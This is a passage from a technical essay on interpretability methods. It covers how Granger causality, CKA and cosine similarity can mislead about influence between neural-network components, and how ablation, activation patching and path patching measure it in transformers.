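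Predicting the second channel requires an estimate of the current level of $u$. The channel's own past gives only a noisy estimate, and the best linear prediction from it has an error variance of 1.44. The first channel records $u$ exactly, and adding its past reduces the error variance to 1.19. Granger causality from the first channel to the second is therefore 0.14 bits. In the other direction it is 0, because a noisy copy adds nothing to an exact one. If both channels are equally noisy, each helps to average out the other's noise, and Granger causality is 0.04 bits in both directions.

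(Arai's finding that simultaneous shocks are harmless does not contradict this. Those shocks are independent from one step to the next, and Arai explicitly leaves autocorrelated hidden signals out of the analysis.)

Differences in noise can also distort estimates of real interactions. In another simulation by Bastos and Schoffelen, two signals influenced each other equally, but adding white noise to one made the clean signal's influence on the noisy one appear stronger than the reverse.

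*Identifying brain effective connectivity patterns from EEG* (Haufe, Nikulin and Nolte, 2011) tested the effect in 100 simulated scalp recordings with 59 sensors each. In the simulations, one source drove another in the opposite half of the brain. Granger causality instead showed influence spreading from the sensors that picked up either source clearly to those that picked it up poorly. Two related measures, the directed transfer function and partial directed coherence, showed the opposite pattern. Rescaling every channel to the same variance reversed that pattern, so the apparent direction of influence depended on the choice of units.

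A forward pass adds no noise, but other information in a component's output can obscure a shared signal as noise would. Suppose one head's recorded signal tracks only the topic of a paragraph, while another's tracks both the topic and the current word. The first signal is a cleaner copy of the topic, so it could appear to Granger-cause the second from one token to the next.

### Mixing

The skull and brain tissue spread the electrical activity of each source to many electrodes, an effect called volume conduction. Each electrode therefore records a weighted sum of sources. Brunner, Billinger and colleagues (2016), in *Volume Conduction Influences Scalp-Based Connectivity Estimates*, show algebraically why this creates false directed links. Take two unconnected sources that keep fractions $a_1$ and $a_2$ of their values from one step to the next, and let channel $i$ record source $j$ with weight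 $m_{ij}$. In a model that predicts both channels from their past, the coefficient on channel 2 in the equation for channel 1 is

$$\frac{m_{11} m_{12} (a_2 - a_1)}{m_{11} m_{22} - m_{12} m_{21}}.$$

Suppose each channel records its own source at full weight and the other at half weight, with $a_1 = 0.9$ and $a_2 = 0.1$. The equation for channel 1 then has a coefficient of −0.53 on channel 2, and the equation for channel 2 has a coefficient of +0.53 on channel 1. Both would be zero without mixing.

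This happens because channel 1's value alone does not show how much of it comes from the slow source, which will persist, and how much from the fast one, which will soon vanish. The second channel mixes the sources differently, so it helps to separate them. If the two sources fade at the same rate, there is no need to separate them, so the false links disappear, but real sources rarely match that closely.

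Brunner and colleagues also simulated three sources under a realistic model of a head, with a single true link from the first to the third. The directed transfer function, which ranges from 0 to 1, gave nonzero values in both directions for every pair of channels. The value was 0.72 for the true link and between 0.08 and 0.17 for the false ones. However, each electrode was directly above its source. With sources farther from the electrodes, the strongest link between channels might not correspond to any link between sources.

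The paper replied to Kaminski and Blinowska, who had argued that volume conduction does not affect the directed transfer function. Their evidence was that adding the same 20 Hz wave to every channel produced no peak at 20 Hz. Brunner and colleagues object that adding one signal to every channel differs from mixing several sources in different proportions, and that the original figure did show changes, including dips at 20 Hz. The algebra seems decisive because it shows that mixing unconnected sources can produce false links.

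### Which remedies work for layers?

Subtracting a reference signal works better in a residual network than it did in the fly data. Subtracting the stream before a layer from the stream after it gives exactly that layer's update. Two consecutive updates are both computed from the stream recorded between the two layers, much as neighbouring differences in the fly data shared an electrode. But this recording has no noise of its own, so the subtraction creates no false correlation.

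This solves the mixing problem but not the common input problem. In the three-component example, the updates of A and B are already separate from the rest of the stream, yet $a$ and $b$ are still identical. Subtracting a third component's output from both would only bring back the problem in the second row of the table, because both signals would then contain that output.

Volume conduction is effectively instantaneous, so neuroscientists can use measures that respond only to delayed coupling. One is the imaginary part of coherency. Coherency is coherence with the phase difference retained, and its imaginary part is zero when two signals rise and fall together. Bastos and Schoffelen simulated 50 recording sites, each of which picked up its own source and the 15 nearest on either side. Coherence was widespread although no sources interacted, while the imaginary part of coherency was close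 to zero.

The imaginary part was less reliable when two of the sources interacted. Switching on an additional, unconnected source changed its value between other sites, even though the true connection stayed the same. This also undermines another common remedy, comparing two experimental conditions and assuming that the effects of mixing cancel.

Discarding zero-lag coupling has no useful equivalent for layers. If we treat token position as time, it would also discard a component's most direct influence on later layers, which has no delay. If we treat depth as time, a common input reaches different layers at different steps, so the measure would keep its delayed effects.

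**Correcting for delayed shocks.** Arai's method estimates the random shocks that drive the source signal and includes them in both the reduced and the full model. The result is then positive only if the source's past improves the prediction beyond what the shocks explain. In the simulations, this removed the false links in large samples but left some in small ones. It also detected fewer true links than the standard test at the same sample size. The method assumes that influence runs in only one direction, which is true of layers in a forward pass. It also assumes that the common input arrives with a single delay, but a signal in the residual stream is available to every later layer.

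Playing both recordings backwards should reverse the apparent direction of influence if a source really drives a target, but not if the asymmetry comes only from noise. For example, the clean and noisy copies of $u$ above have the same statistics in both time directions, so the 0.14 bits would still point from the clean copy to the noisy one. A researcher could reverse a transformer's recordings along token positions, but the test is less useful there because the architecture already shows which components could influence which.

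The architecture allows a more direct check, because a later layer cannot influence an earlier one at any token position when a transformer processes a fixed text. Any Granger causality measured from later to earlier layers must therefore be false, and its size gives some idea of how large false values can be in that network. The error in the other direction may differ, since the signals may be cleaner in some layers than in others.

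**Conditioning on the common input** is the most general remedy. The main obstacle in neuroscience is that nobody may have recorded that input. Bastos and Schoffelen cite recordings by Saalmann and colleagues from two areas of the cortex and from the thalamus, a structure deeper in the brain. Coherence between the cortical areas in one frequency band almost vanished after conditioning on the thalamus. Without the thalamic recording, the coherence would have looked like a direct connection.

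Researchers can record every possible common input in an artificial network, but conditioning on all of them can hide true links as well as false ones.

### Why redundant variables hide true links

In the three-component example, conditioning on $s$ hid the true link from A to C because $s$ and $a$ were identical. Imperfect copies can hide a link too. Suppose that component A's output $a$ has variance 1 and that C adds noise of variance 1 to it, so $c = a + \text{noise}$. On its own, $a$ gives 0.5 bit about $c$. Now suppose that other components also carry noisy copies of $a$, which C never reads:

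| Copies in the conditioning set | Information that $a$ adds about $c$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 bit |
| one, with noise variance 1 | 0.29 bit |
| ten, each with noise variance 1 | 0.06 bit |
| one hundred, each with noise variance 1 | 0.007 bit |
| one, with noise variance 0.01 | 0.007 bit |

In every row, $c$ depends on $a$ equally strongly. The copies predict $c$ only because they resemble $a$, but the calculation attributes to them the information they share with $a$. A hundred poor copies hide the link exactly as much as one good copy, because averaging them reduces their independent noise to a variance of 0.01, the same as the good copy's. In a language model, a researcher can easily condition on hundreds of components at once, which can hide the true link even if none of them is a good copy.

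Leaving the copies out instead brings back the false links from common inputs. *Neural Networks with Non-Uniform Embedding and Explicit Validation Phase* (Montalto, Stramaglia and colleagues, 2015) proposes a compromise. Like optimal causal entropy, its method adds the best remaining predictor at each step, and it stops when no remaining predictor helps enough. The paper reports that this improves on traditional Granger causality when variables are redundant.

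Choosing a smaller set of predictors avoids dividing the credit among a hundred copies, but the credit then goes to the best predictor, which may not be the component that C reads. If the researcher reduces A's output to a single number and loses part of the signal, another component's copy may predict $c$ better and be chosen instead of A.

### Networks that look alike because of their inputs

Two separate networks are the clearest case of similarity without influence, because no signal passes between them. Researchers often compare such networks with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. For each layer, they make a table of the similarities between its activations for every pair of inputs. The CKA score measures how well the two tables agree, on a scale from 0 to 1.

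Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, point out that the inputs have their own similarity table. Two images with nearly identical pixels will usually produce similar activations in the first layers of almost any network, trained or not. The similarities between inputs therefore influence both of the networks being compared.

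Their correction finds the multiple of the input table that best fits each layer's table and subtracts it from that layer's table. The subtraction can create negative eigenvalues, which CKA does not allow, so the correction removes them before computing the score as usual.

They illustrated the problem with the first layer of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, using 20 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. One comparison was between two randomized networks, which they made by adding different random noise to every weight of a trained one. The other was between a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and a version of it with further training on CIFAR-10:

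| Networks compared | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Two randomized networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Trained network and its further-trained version | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Before the correction, the randomized networks scored as more similar to each other than the related ones did. The correction reversed this order, but the randomized networks still scored 0.43, so a corrected score well above zero is not evidence of learned similarity.

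A larger test used 50 randomized networks to establish how high the score could be by chance. Cui and colleagues then compared the ImageNet network with 50 others trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and counted how many pairs scored clearly above that level. In the fourth of the network's eight blocks of layers, no pairs did so under ordinary CKA when the randomized networks were made by adding noise, and 28% did when they were made by shuffling weights. Under corrected CKA, all of the pairs did in both cases. From the fifth block onwards, no more than a few percent did under either version, perhaps because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different kinds of objects and the deeper layers really differ.

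The benefit also depended on the quantity being predicted. For a language model further trained on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian text, the rank correlation between network similarity and language similarity rose from −0.36 to 0.92. For networks tested on distorted images, the correlation between similarity and differences in accuracy rose only from 0.139 to 0.145.

Since the correction works best in early layers, Cui and colleagues also tried subtracting the previous layer's table instead of the input table. This made it easier to distinguish trained from randomized networks in the deeper blocks. But it also removes everything the layer shares with the previous one, including what the network has learned up to that point, and they warn that the score eventually stops reflecting whether two networks behave alike.

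## What do residual connections do to similarity and prediction between layers?

Residual connections copy each layer's input into its output, which accounts for much of what the outputs of consecutive layers have in common. Recordings of the residual stream therefore resemble each other, and one can be used to predict another, whether or not the layers in between use what they receive.

### Copying without reading

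Take one coordinate of the stream. It starts with variance 1 across inputs, and every layer adds an independent random update with variance 0.01. No layer reads anything. The stream after $n$ layers consists of the stream after $m$ layers plus later additions that have nothing to do with it, so the covariance of the two is simply the variance of the earlier one. Their correlation is

$$\rho_{m,n} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.01m}{1 + 0.01n}}.$$

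| Recordings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Initial stream, and stream 20 layers later | $1/\sqrt{1.2} = 0.91$ |
| Initial stream, and stream 80 layers later | $1/\sqrt{1.8} = 0.75$ |
| Stream after 60 layers, and after 80 | $\sqrt{1.6/1.8} = 0.94$ |
| Updates of any two layers | 0 |

The initial residual stream predicts 56% of the variance of the stream 80 layers later. The correlation between the streams at two layers falls as the layers get farther apart. At a fixed distance, it rises with depth because each update is a smaller share of a larger sum.

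The earlier stream does affect the later one here. Raising the initial value by 1 would also raise the value 80 layers later by 1. But the layers would produce the same updates with or without this change, so the correlation is not evidence about them. Because the stream is a running sum, comparing it at two depths means comparing a sum with a longer sum that includes it.

Recording updates removes this overlap, but it does not make every similarity score informative. In the three-component example, A and B copy the input $s$, and C copies A's output. Cosine similarity, a common score, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

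| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the streams after each | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Cosine similarity of the updates | 0 | 0 |
| CKA of the updates | 1 | 1 |
| What happens to the second output if the first flips | nothing | it flips |

The stream comparison scores A and B higher than A and C, even though A does not influence B, because B runs sooner after A. The components write to different slots, so their updates have a cosine similarity of 0 whatever they write. CKA ignores direction and compares only how each update arranges the inputs, which is identical for all copies of one signal.

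### Successive layers of a language model

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) measured correlations of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 coordinates. They recorded the stream at the last token of each of 1,000 short Wikipedia passages. They did this before each attention step and each MLP block, which gave 64 recording points. For each coordinate, they computed the correlation across passages between successive recording points. It exceeded 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth.

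A residual connection copies every coordinate to itself, so high correlations between layers should be expected. This continuity has been called unexpected because individual coordinates have no special status in the architecture. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and have the same model. But the residual connection would still copy every coordinate to itself after the rotation. The rise in correlation with depth is not surprising either. If each step added an update that was independent of the stream's contents and had half the variance of the initial stream, the correlation would start at 0.82 and reach 0.99 by the last of the 63 transitions.

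Fernando and Guitchounts also found higher correlations across attention steps than across MLP blocks. If an update is independent of the stream, the same calculation gives a squared correlation equal to the stream's variance divided by the combined variance of stream and update. The higher correlations therefore suggest that attention changed the stream less than the MLP blocks did, which is also their interpretation.

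Their estimates of mutual information between successive recording points fell sharply in the early layers, while the correlations and the size of the activations grew. This could not happen with Gaussian signals, whose mutual information is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$. In the calculation above, it would rise from 0.8 to 3.0 bits. For other distributions, mutual information can fall while correlation grows, because it also counts nonlinear dependence. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the model spreads information over more dimensions and comes to favour simpler, linear relationships.

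The reported fall in mutual information may partly or wholly reflect the size of the activations, which grow with depth. They estimated smooth probability densities from the data, and their printed formula adds up the density-weighted terms without multiplying each by the area it represents. Doubling every activation leaves mutual information unchanged but cuts the joint density to a quarter, so with a fixed number of evaluation points, the sum would also fall to a quarter. If the code includes the area factor missing from the printed formula, this explanation doesn't apply, and the fall could be a real loss of nonlinear dependence.

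### Similarity that falls with distance

Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, measured the cosine similarity between every pair of layers in DeiT-S, a transformer that classifies images. They compared representations at the token position used for classification and averaged the similarity over images. Similarity rose steadily as the layers got closer together. On CIFAR-10 the later layers were all very similar to each other, while on the larger ImageNet dataset similarity dropped quickly with distance and was near zero for layers far apart.

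They explain the pattern with a theorem. If the stream moves in a straight line from its first value to its last, its similarity to a later layer must increase along the way. They acknowledge that real networks may only approximate a straight line. The random updates above produce the same pattern without following a straight line, so the pattern alone cannot show that the layers are gradually refining an answer.

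They subtracted the average vector before comparing layers, a step that matters for other studies too. Suppose two vectors share a constant part of length 10, and each also has an independent part of length 1 that varies with the input. Their cosine similarity is about 0.99, even though the varying parts are unrelated. Raw cosine similarity includes the mean, which a correlation across inputs subtracts automatically.

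The initial token vector remains detectable in the stream through many layers. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, compared the stream at each layer with the model's table of token vectors. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the stream at each position matched the current token until about layer 17, then began to match the next token, which the model has to predict. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed the same switch at other depths. A researcher who can identify the current token from the stream at layer 15 therefore learns little about what layers 1 to 14 did with it.

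Lys and colleagues also trained GPT-2-style models with 150 million parameters in which a layer weakened the copied signal by multiplying the incoming stream by a factor below 1 before adding its update. Removing the copy entirely made training worse, but weakening it at the first layer improved predictions on held-out text. When the model could learn where to weaken it, scores on four text collections rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points. The model may therefore do slightly better with less of the copied signal, but gains this small are weak evidence about what later layers use.

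### Inside a block and after the addition

Image networks called ResNets also have residual connections. Each block passes its input through a few processing steps and adds the result to that input. CKA maps look very different when activations are recorded inside the block, before the addition, than when they are recorded after it.

Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, trained some ResNet-50 networks on labelled CIFAR-10 images and others without labels, by matching differently distorted versions of the same image. Recordings taken after the residual addition were highly similar between the two kinds of network at corresponding depths until the final layers, while recordings from inside the residual blocks were similar only in the very early layers.

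Grigg and colleagues conclude that the two methods build similar representations by dissimilar means. But each network carries its early representations forward, and these were already similar between the two networks. Some of the similarity in deeper layers could therefore have been carried over from early layers, including similarity that comes from the images themselves. They did not test how much of the similarity arose this way.

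*Uncovering the Representation of Spiking Neural Networks Trained with Surrogate Gradient* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2023) shows this pattern in more detail. It compares a spiking ResNet-110 with an ordinary one, layer by layer. Each unit in a spiking network outputs only a 0 or a 1 at each of several time steps, which makes it more like a biological neuron than an ordinary unit is. CKA between the two networks fell whenever the signal passed through a convolution or a spiking layer and returned to nearly 1 at each residual addition, so the plot of CKA against depth had a sawtooth shape.

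The researchers removed the residual connections from one of the three stages of a spiking ResNet-56 and compared the network's layers with each other to see whether the connections were responsible for the similarity. Blocks with residual connections remained similar to the previous stage, while blocks without them differed from it significantly. This is good evidence that the connections keep each stage similar to the previous one.

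All the layers in the stage that had lost its residual connections still resembled each other, so copying is not the only source of similarity. This makes sense because each layer still computes its output from the previous one. Removing the connections also affects what a network can learn. With none at all, the accuracy of the spiking ResNet-56 fell from 91.94% to 33.61%, and a 74-layer version scored 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. A change in the CKA map after such a removal may therefore reflect different learning as well as less copying.

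Jiang and colleagues removed residual connections from a much simpler network, a nine-layer MLP that recognizes handwritten digits. They compared each layer with the last layer and applied the network's final classifier directly to each layer. With residual connections, CKA, cosine similarity and the classifier's accuracy all followed the same trend. Without them, CKA no longer matched the other two.

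They attribute this to rotation. A layer can rotate its representations of the inputs without changing how they are arranged relative to one another. CKA is unaffected by the rotation, but the final classifier fails because it relies on information being in particular directions. Residual connections discourage such rotations because each layer's output includes its input in the original directions. Cosine similarity can therefore be meaningful between distant layers of a transformer, whereas in a network without residual connections it might compare unrelated coordinates. For the same reason, residual connections raise cosine similarity even when CKA would have been high without them.

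### Where a recording separates earlier from later computation

To describe everything that passes from the first half of a network to the second, a researcher needs to record at a point that no information can bypass. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that in a network with residual connections, this point comes after a layer's update is added to the stream. The update alone is not enough, because the residual connection carries the rest of the stream around the layer. In the three-component example, B's update does not contain A's contribution to slot 2, which is all that C reads.

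In a transformer, the recording must also include every token position, because later layers can attend to any earlier position. At the last layer, one position is enough when only one prediction matters, because the model makes that prediction from that position alone. In a network with several residual streams, the recording must include all of them.

Experiments on Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, show that an incomplete recording point can weaken the effect of altering a layer. Researchers altered the model's internal record of the board at the last token position to see whether its predicted moves would change. Altering one layer had some effect, but altering several worked better. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg explain that the earlier positions still held the original information, which re-entered the last position through later layers.

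The recording point also matters when evaluating similarity measures. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 measures in *ReSi*. One test checks whether a measure gives lower scores to layers that are farther apart, on the assumption that more processing separates them. They recorded only where no residual connection bypassed the recording point, and warn that this assumption may otherwise fail. Each recording therefore captures everything passed to later layers, but a measure could still pass the test only because residual connections copy earlier activations forward. For example, correlation would get a perfect result on the independent updates described at the start of this section.

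Researchers should record the residual stream after a layer's update has been added if they want the complete state, and the update itself if they want to know what that layer contributed.

### Why conditioning on the stream hides every earlier component

A complete recording of the stream causes the opposite problem for predictive measures. The stream that enters a layer, at all token positions, determines everything the layer computes. If $h_l$ is that stream, $u_l$ the layer's update and $u_k$ the update of any earlier layer, then

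$$H(u_l \mid h_l) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad I(u_l ; u_k \mid h_l) = 0.$$

Nothing remains for the earlier layer to predict, so the result is zero for every earlier component, even those the later layer depends on most. The same applies to part of a layer, such as a single head.

Conditioning on the stream from an earlier layer does not help, because the complete stream at any layer determines the stream at every later layer. At layer 0, conditioning on the complete stream means holding the prompt fixed, so no activation varies.

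The alternative is to condition on part of the stream, which leaves some common inputs uncontrolled. The three-component example shows this trade-off when each component adds noise to its copy. Let $s$ and all the noises have variance 1.

| Conditioning set | Information from A about C | Information from B about C |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.79 bit | 0.13 bit |
| $s$ measured with noise of variance 1 | 0.66 bit | 0.05 bit |
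| $s$ exactly | 0.50 bit | 0 |
| the complete stream entering C | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on the exact value of $s$ gives the right pattern, but the researcher has to know how the components are connected to choose $s$. In the second row, the researcher has only a rough measurement of the common input, so part of the false link remains. Reducing a residual stream of thousands of dimensions to a few summary numbers would have a similar effect.

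For a transformer, one might condition only on the residual stream that the source receives at its own token position. If the source is an MLP block, the result is still zero, because the block reads nothing else. If the source is an attention head, the measure can detect information that the head fetched from other positions. But a head in a later layer may fetch the same information independently, in which case the earlier head would help to predict the later one without influencing it.

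### Normalization connects components that share no direction

The calculations so far have left out Norm, the step that rescales the stream before each component reads it. Csordás and colleagues note that most models now use a version called RMSNorm. Leaving aside its learned scaling factors, it is

$$\mathrm{Norm}(h) = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert h \rVert}\, h,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of the vector. Everything a component reads at a position is therefore divided by the length of the whole stream at that position. Any component that changes the length changes what every later component reads there, even if they share no direction.

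Adding Norm to the three-component example lets B affect C, even though C still reads only slot 2. The stream that enters C is $(s, a, b, 0)$. When all three outputs have size 1, Norm turns the 1 in slot 2 into $2/\sqrt{3} = 1.15$. C would read 1.41 if B wrote nothing and 0.20 if B wrote 10.

This influence is real but carries very little information, because it can only scale all later readings up or down together. Setting $b$ to 0 affects C because it changes the length of the stream, but flipping $b$ from +1 to −1 leaves the length unchanged and has no effect on C.

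How strong could the effect be? If an update is at right angles to the stream and its length is a fraction $r$ of the stream's, it shrinks every reading of the existing content by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$:

| Length of update relative to stream | Reduction in readings of existing content |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 1 | 29% |

Only large updates matter much in this way. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of all the coordinates before rescaling, so writing to one coordinate shifts the others too. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much influence between a trained model's components runs through normalization.

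Observational measures can produce both false negatives and false positives here. If a component always adds the same length, its effect on the scale never varies, so no statistic computed from recordings will detect it. If the length of the stream varies between inputs, all later readings at that position grow and shrink together, and the length acts as a common input. A researcher who reduces each component's output to its size is particularly likely to mistake this shared variation for influence between components.

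### The size and direction of updates

Researchers sometimes use the size of a layer's update to measure how much the layer does. Csordás and colleagues measured this in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. They divided the length of each update by the length of the stream it was added to, for whole layers and for attention and MLP steps separately. They also computed the cosine similarity between the update and the stream. A positive value suggests that the layer strengthens what is already in the stream, a negative value that it erases some of it, and zero that it writes something new.

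| Depth | Relative size of updates | Direction relative to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Very start | steady level | near zero, then mostly positive |
| Rest of the first half | steady level | mostly negative |
| Second half | much smaller, especially for attention | positive |
| Last few layers | larger again | |

Updates would shrink somewhat relative to the stream even if every layer were equally important. In an untrained model, Norm gives every step an input of standard size, so all the updates have about the same expected length, while the stream grows as they accumulate. Training could offset this by giving later layers larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues note that most training methods penalize large weights.

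However, accumulation alone would make the relative size of the updates decline gradually. If all updates were independent and the same length as the initial stream, their relative size would be 0.32 at the tenth layer, 0.16 at the fortieth and 0.11 at the eightieth. In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative size instead stays steady through the first half of the layers and drops sharply near the middle, at about the depth where the cosine similarity changes sign, so something about the layers themselves probably changes there.

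The cosine similarities are harder to interpret. Csordás and colleagues note that networks probably store many features in overlapping directions, so strengthening one may look like altering another. They also note that if a layer both erases old content and writes new content, the new content does not show up in the score. Suppose an update removes a tenth of the stream and adds a new vector at right angles to the stream and half as long. The cosine similarity is −0.20, which looks like erasure, although the new content makes up 96% of the update's squared length.

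Norm adds a third difficulty. An update that points in exactly the same direction as the stream only makes the stream longer, and Norm removes that change before the next component reads it. An update can therefore have a positive cosine similarity with the stream and no immediate effect. To change what later components read, it has to change the stream's direction.

A small update can still have a large influence, because components do not read all directions in the stream equally. The stream of Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 dimensions. If its length is 100 and it is spread evenly across them, a typical coordinate has a size of about 1.1. An update of length 1 is only 1% of the stream's length, but if it falls entirely on one coordinate, it can nearly double that coordinate's value. A later head that reads that direction would receive a very different input. The effect could be larger still if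 the head would otherwise give two token positions almost equal weight, because a small change could then determine which one it draws on. Conversely, a large update may have little effect beyond its influence on Norm if no later component reads the directions it occupies.

The size of a layer's update can be a misleading measure of its influence. In Llama 3.1 70B, the later layers' updates are small relative to the residual stream and have little effect on what subsequent layers compute. Yet Csordás and colleagues found that skipping one of these layers changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping an earlier layer. The output step reads the final stream directly, so a late layer can affect the answer without any other layer using its update.

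## How is influence measured by intervening?

A researcher can test whether one component influences another by changing the first and observing the second. In the three-component example, $a$, $b$ and $c$ always match the input $s$, so we can infer from $a$ being −1 that $b$ and $c$ are −1 too. But if $s$ is +1 and we set $a$ to −1, $b$ stays at +1 because B still reads +1 from slot 1, while $c$ becomes −1 because C reads −1 from slot 2. If we set $a$ to 0 instead, $b$ stays at +1 and $c$ becomes 0.

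The standard notation for this difference is an operator called do, from Judea Pearl's work on causation:

$$P(b=-1 \mid a=-1) = 1, \qquad P(b=-1 \mid do(a=-1)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The first probability covers only the inputs on which $a$ happens to be −1. The second covers all inputs, with $a$ forced to −1. The change does not affect B, which still copies $s$, and $s$ is −1 on half of the inputs.

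A forward pass is deterministic, so two runs on the same input differ only in the researcher's change and its effects. One pair of runs gives the exact effect of the change on that input. Signals that feed both the altered component and the affected one cannot distort this measurement, because they are the same in both runs. Researchers still average over many inputs, since a component may matter on some and not on others.

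One altered run also shows the effect on every later component. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks in total, so 156 altered runs per prompt cover every source. The number of runs grows with the number of pairs of components only when the researcher wants to know which effects are direct.

### What to put in place of the original value

The result depends on the replacement value. Suppose A adds 5 to its copy of $s$, so $a = s + 5$, and C still copies $a$. When $s$ is +1, $a$ and $c$ are both 6.

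| Replacement for $a$ | $c$ afterwards | Change in $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (zero ablation) | 0 | −6 |
| Average over inputs (mean ablation) | 5 | −1 |
| Value from a randomly chosen input (resampling) | 6 or 4 | 0 or −2 |
| Value from an input with $s = -1$ (activation patching) | 4 | −2 |

In each case everything after A can respond, so the results are total effects.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose between these options when they studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of cases. Zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components use the average output of earlier ones as a constant. Mean ablation keeps that constant and removes only what varies between prompts, such as which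 name a head passes on.

Which information counts as constant depends on the prompts in the average. Every sentence in this task repeats one of the names, so an average over them would still contain the fact that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. They averaged separately for each sentence template so that the word at a given position always had the same grammatical role.

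If a component's output never varies, mean ablation, resampling and activation patching all replace it with the same value and show no effect. Only zero ablation can reveal that later layers depend on it, although those layers may never normally receive zero.

A wrong signal can also do more damage than no signal. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compared the two in GPT-2 small on factual prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". They treated each layer's attention step and MLP block as separate components, 24 in all. At the last token, they replaced a component's output either with zero or with its output on a similar prompt. They then measured the change in $Y$, the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one:

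$$ST = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - Y_{\text{altered}})^2\right]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

This adapts the Sobol index, a statistic engineers use to measure how much each input of a model contributes to the variance of its output. The score is 1 if the replacement changes $Y$ as much as switching to an unrelated prompt would. For the first layer's MLP block, swapping scored 0.181 and zeroing scored about 0.078. When the task was to complete a sentence with a name, zeroing the same block did more damage than swapping, so the difference is not a fixed property of the block.

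Guo and colleagues stress that this block ranks first of the 24 by swapping but ninth by zero ablation. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because the block also ranked first under mean ablation scored by squared change. Replacing the block's output with random noise scored 0.101, which suggests that much of the swap's effect does not depend on what the replacement contains.

The choice of replacement prompt can show what a component passes on. Guo and colleagues used prompts that shared either the subject or the relation (for instance, "is a citizen of") with the original:

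| Replacement prompt | First MLP block | Attention in the tenth layer |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject and relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| Same relation | 0.081 | little change |
| Same subject | 0.172 | 0.014 |

The MLP block therefore mostly carries information about the relation, and the attention step mostly about the subject. Granger causality doesn't show which information each component carries, which was the objection Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover raised against it.

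Activation patching can break a normal run, which tests whether a component is necessary, or repair a run on a different input, which tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. Suppose C writes the larger of $a$ and $b$. With $s = +1$, replacing $a$ with −1 changes nothing because $b$ is still +1, so $a$ is not necessary. With $s = -1$, replacing $a$ with +1 raises $c$ to +1, so $a$ is sufficient.

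When a researcher patches one component, the resulting change in the output is called that component's total effect. Statisticians who study mediation call the same number the natural indirect effect of the input through that component, because they treat the input as the cause and the component as a step between it and the output. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) uses the second term.

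### Direct effects and paths

In the three-component example, A can affect C by only one route, so the total and direct effects are the same. They can differ if B reads slot 2 instead of slot 1 and C combines slots 2 and 3. The table shows what happens to $c$ when $s$ is +1 and we set A's output to 0. To measure the direct effect, we let C read the 0 but keep B's output at its original value. To measure the effect through B, we let B read the 0 but have C read the original $a$ in slot 2.

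| What B and C write | Total effect | Direct effect | Effect through B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b = a$, $c = a + b$ | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| $b = -a$, $c = a + b$ | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| $b = a$, $c = a \times b$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A total effect of zero can therefore result from two strong effects that cancel. In the last row, the direct effect and the effect through B add up to more than the total because C multiplies its inputs, so losing either one brings its output to 0. Direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to add up to the total only when everything involved is linear.

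The last column is a path-specific effect, the effect along chosen routes only. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to measure such effects between attention heads. They recorded the model's activations on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. To test one head's effect on a chosen target, they ran the original sentence again but replaced that head's output with its output from the other version, while the heads in between kept their original outputs. The change could reach the target only through residual connections and MLP blocks. Everything after the target responded normally, and they measured how much the model's preference for the right name changed.

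They first measured each head's effect on the model's output. Patching any of three heads in the tenth and eleventh layers greatly reduced the preference for the right name, and patching either of two others greatly increased it. They then measured effects on the three helpful heads and found four earlier heads that influence where those three attend. Working backwards this way, they found 26 heads that together account for most of the model's performance on the task.

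Wang and colleagues call these effects direct, but they include any influence a head has through an MLP block. That influence may matter, because the model still did well when any single MLP block after the first was removed, but could not do the task when all of those blocks were removed together.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to any set of routes from input to output. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each with a residual connection. Written out in full, its output is $f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$. The input appears four times, once for each route through the network, so they give each appearance its own label:

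$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

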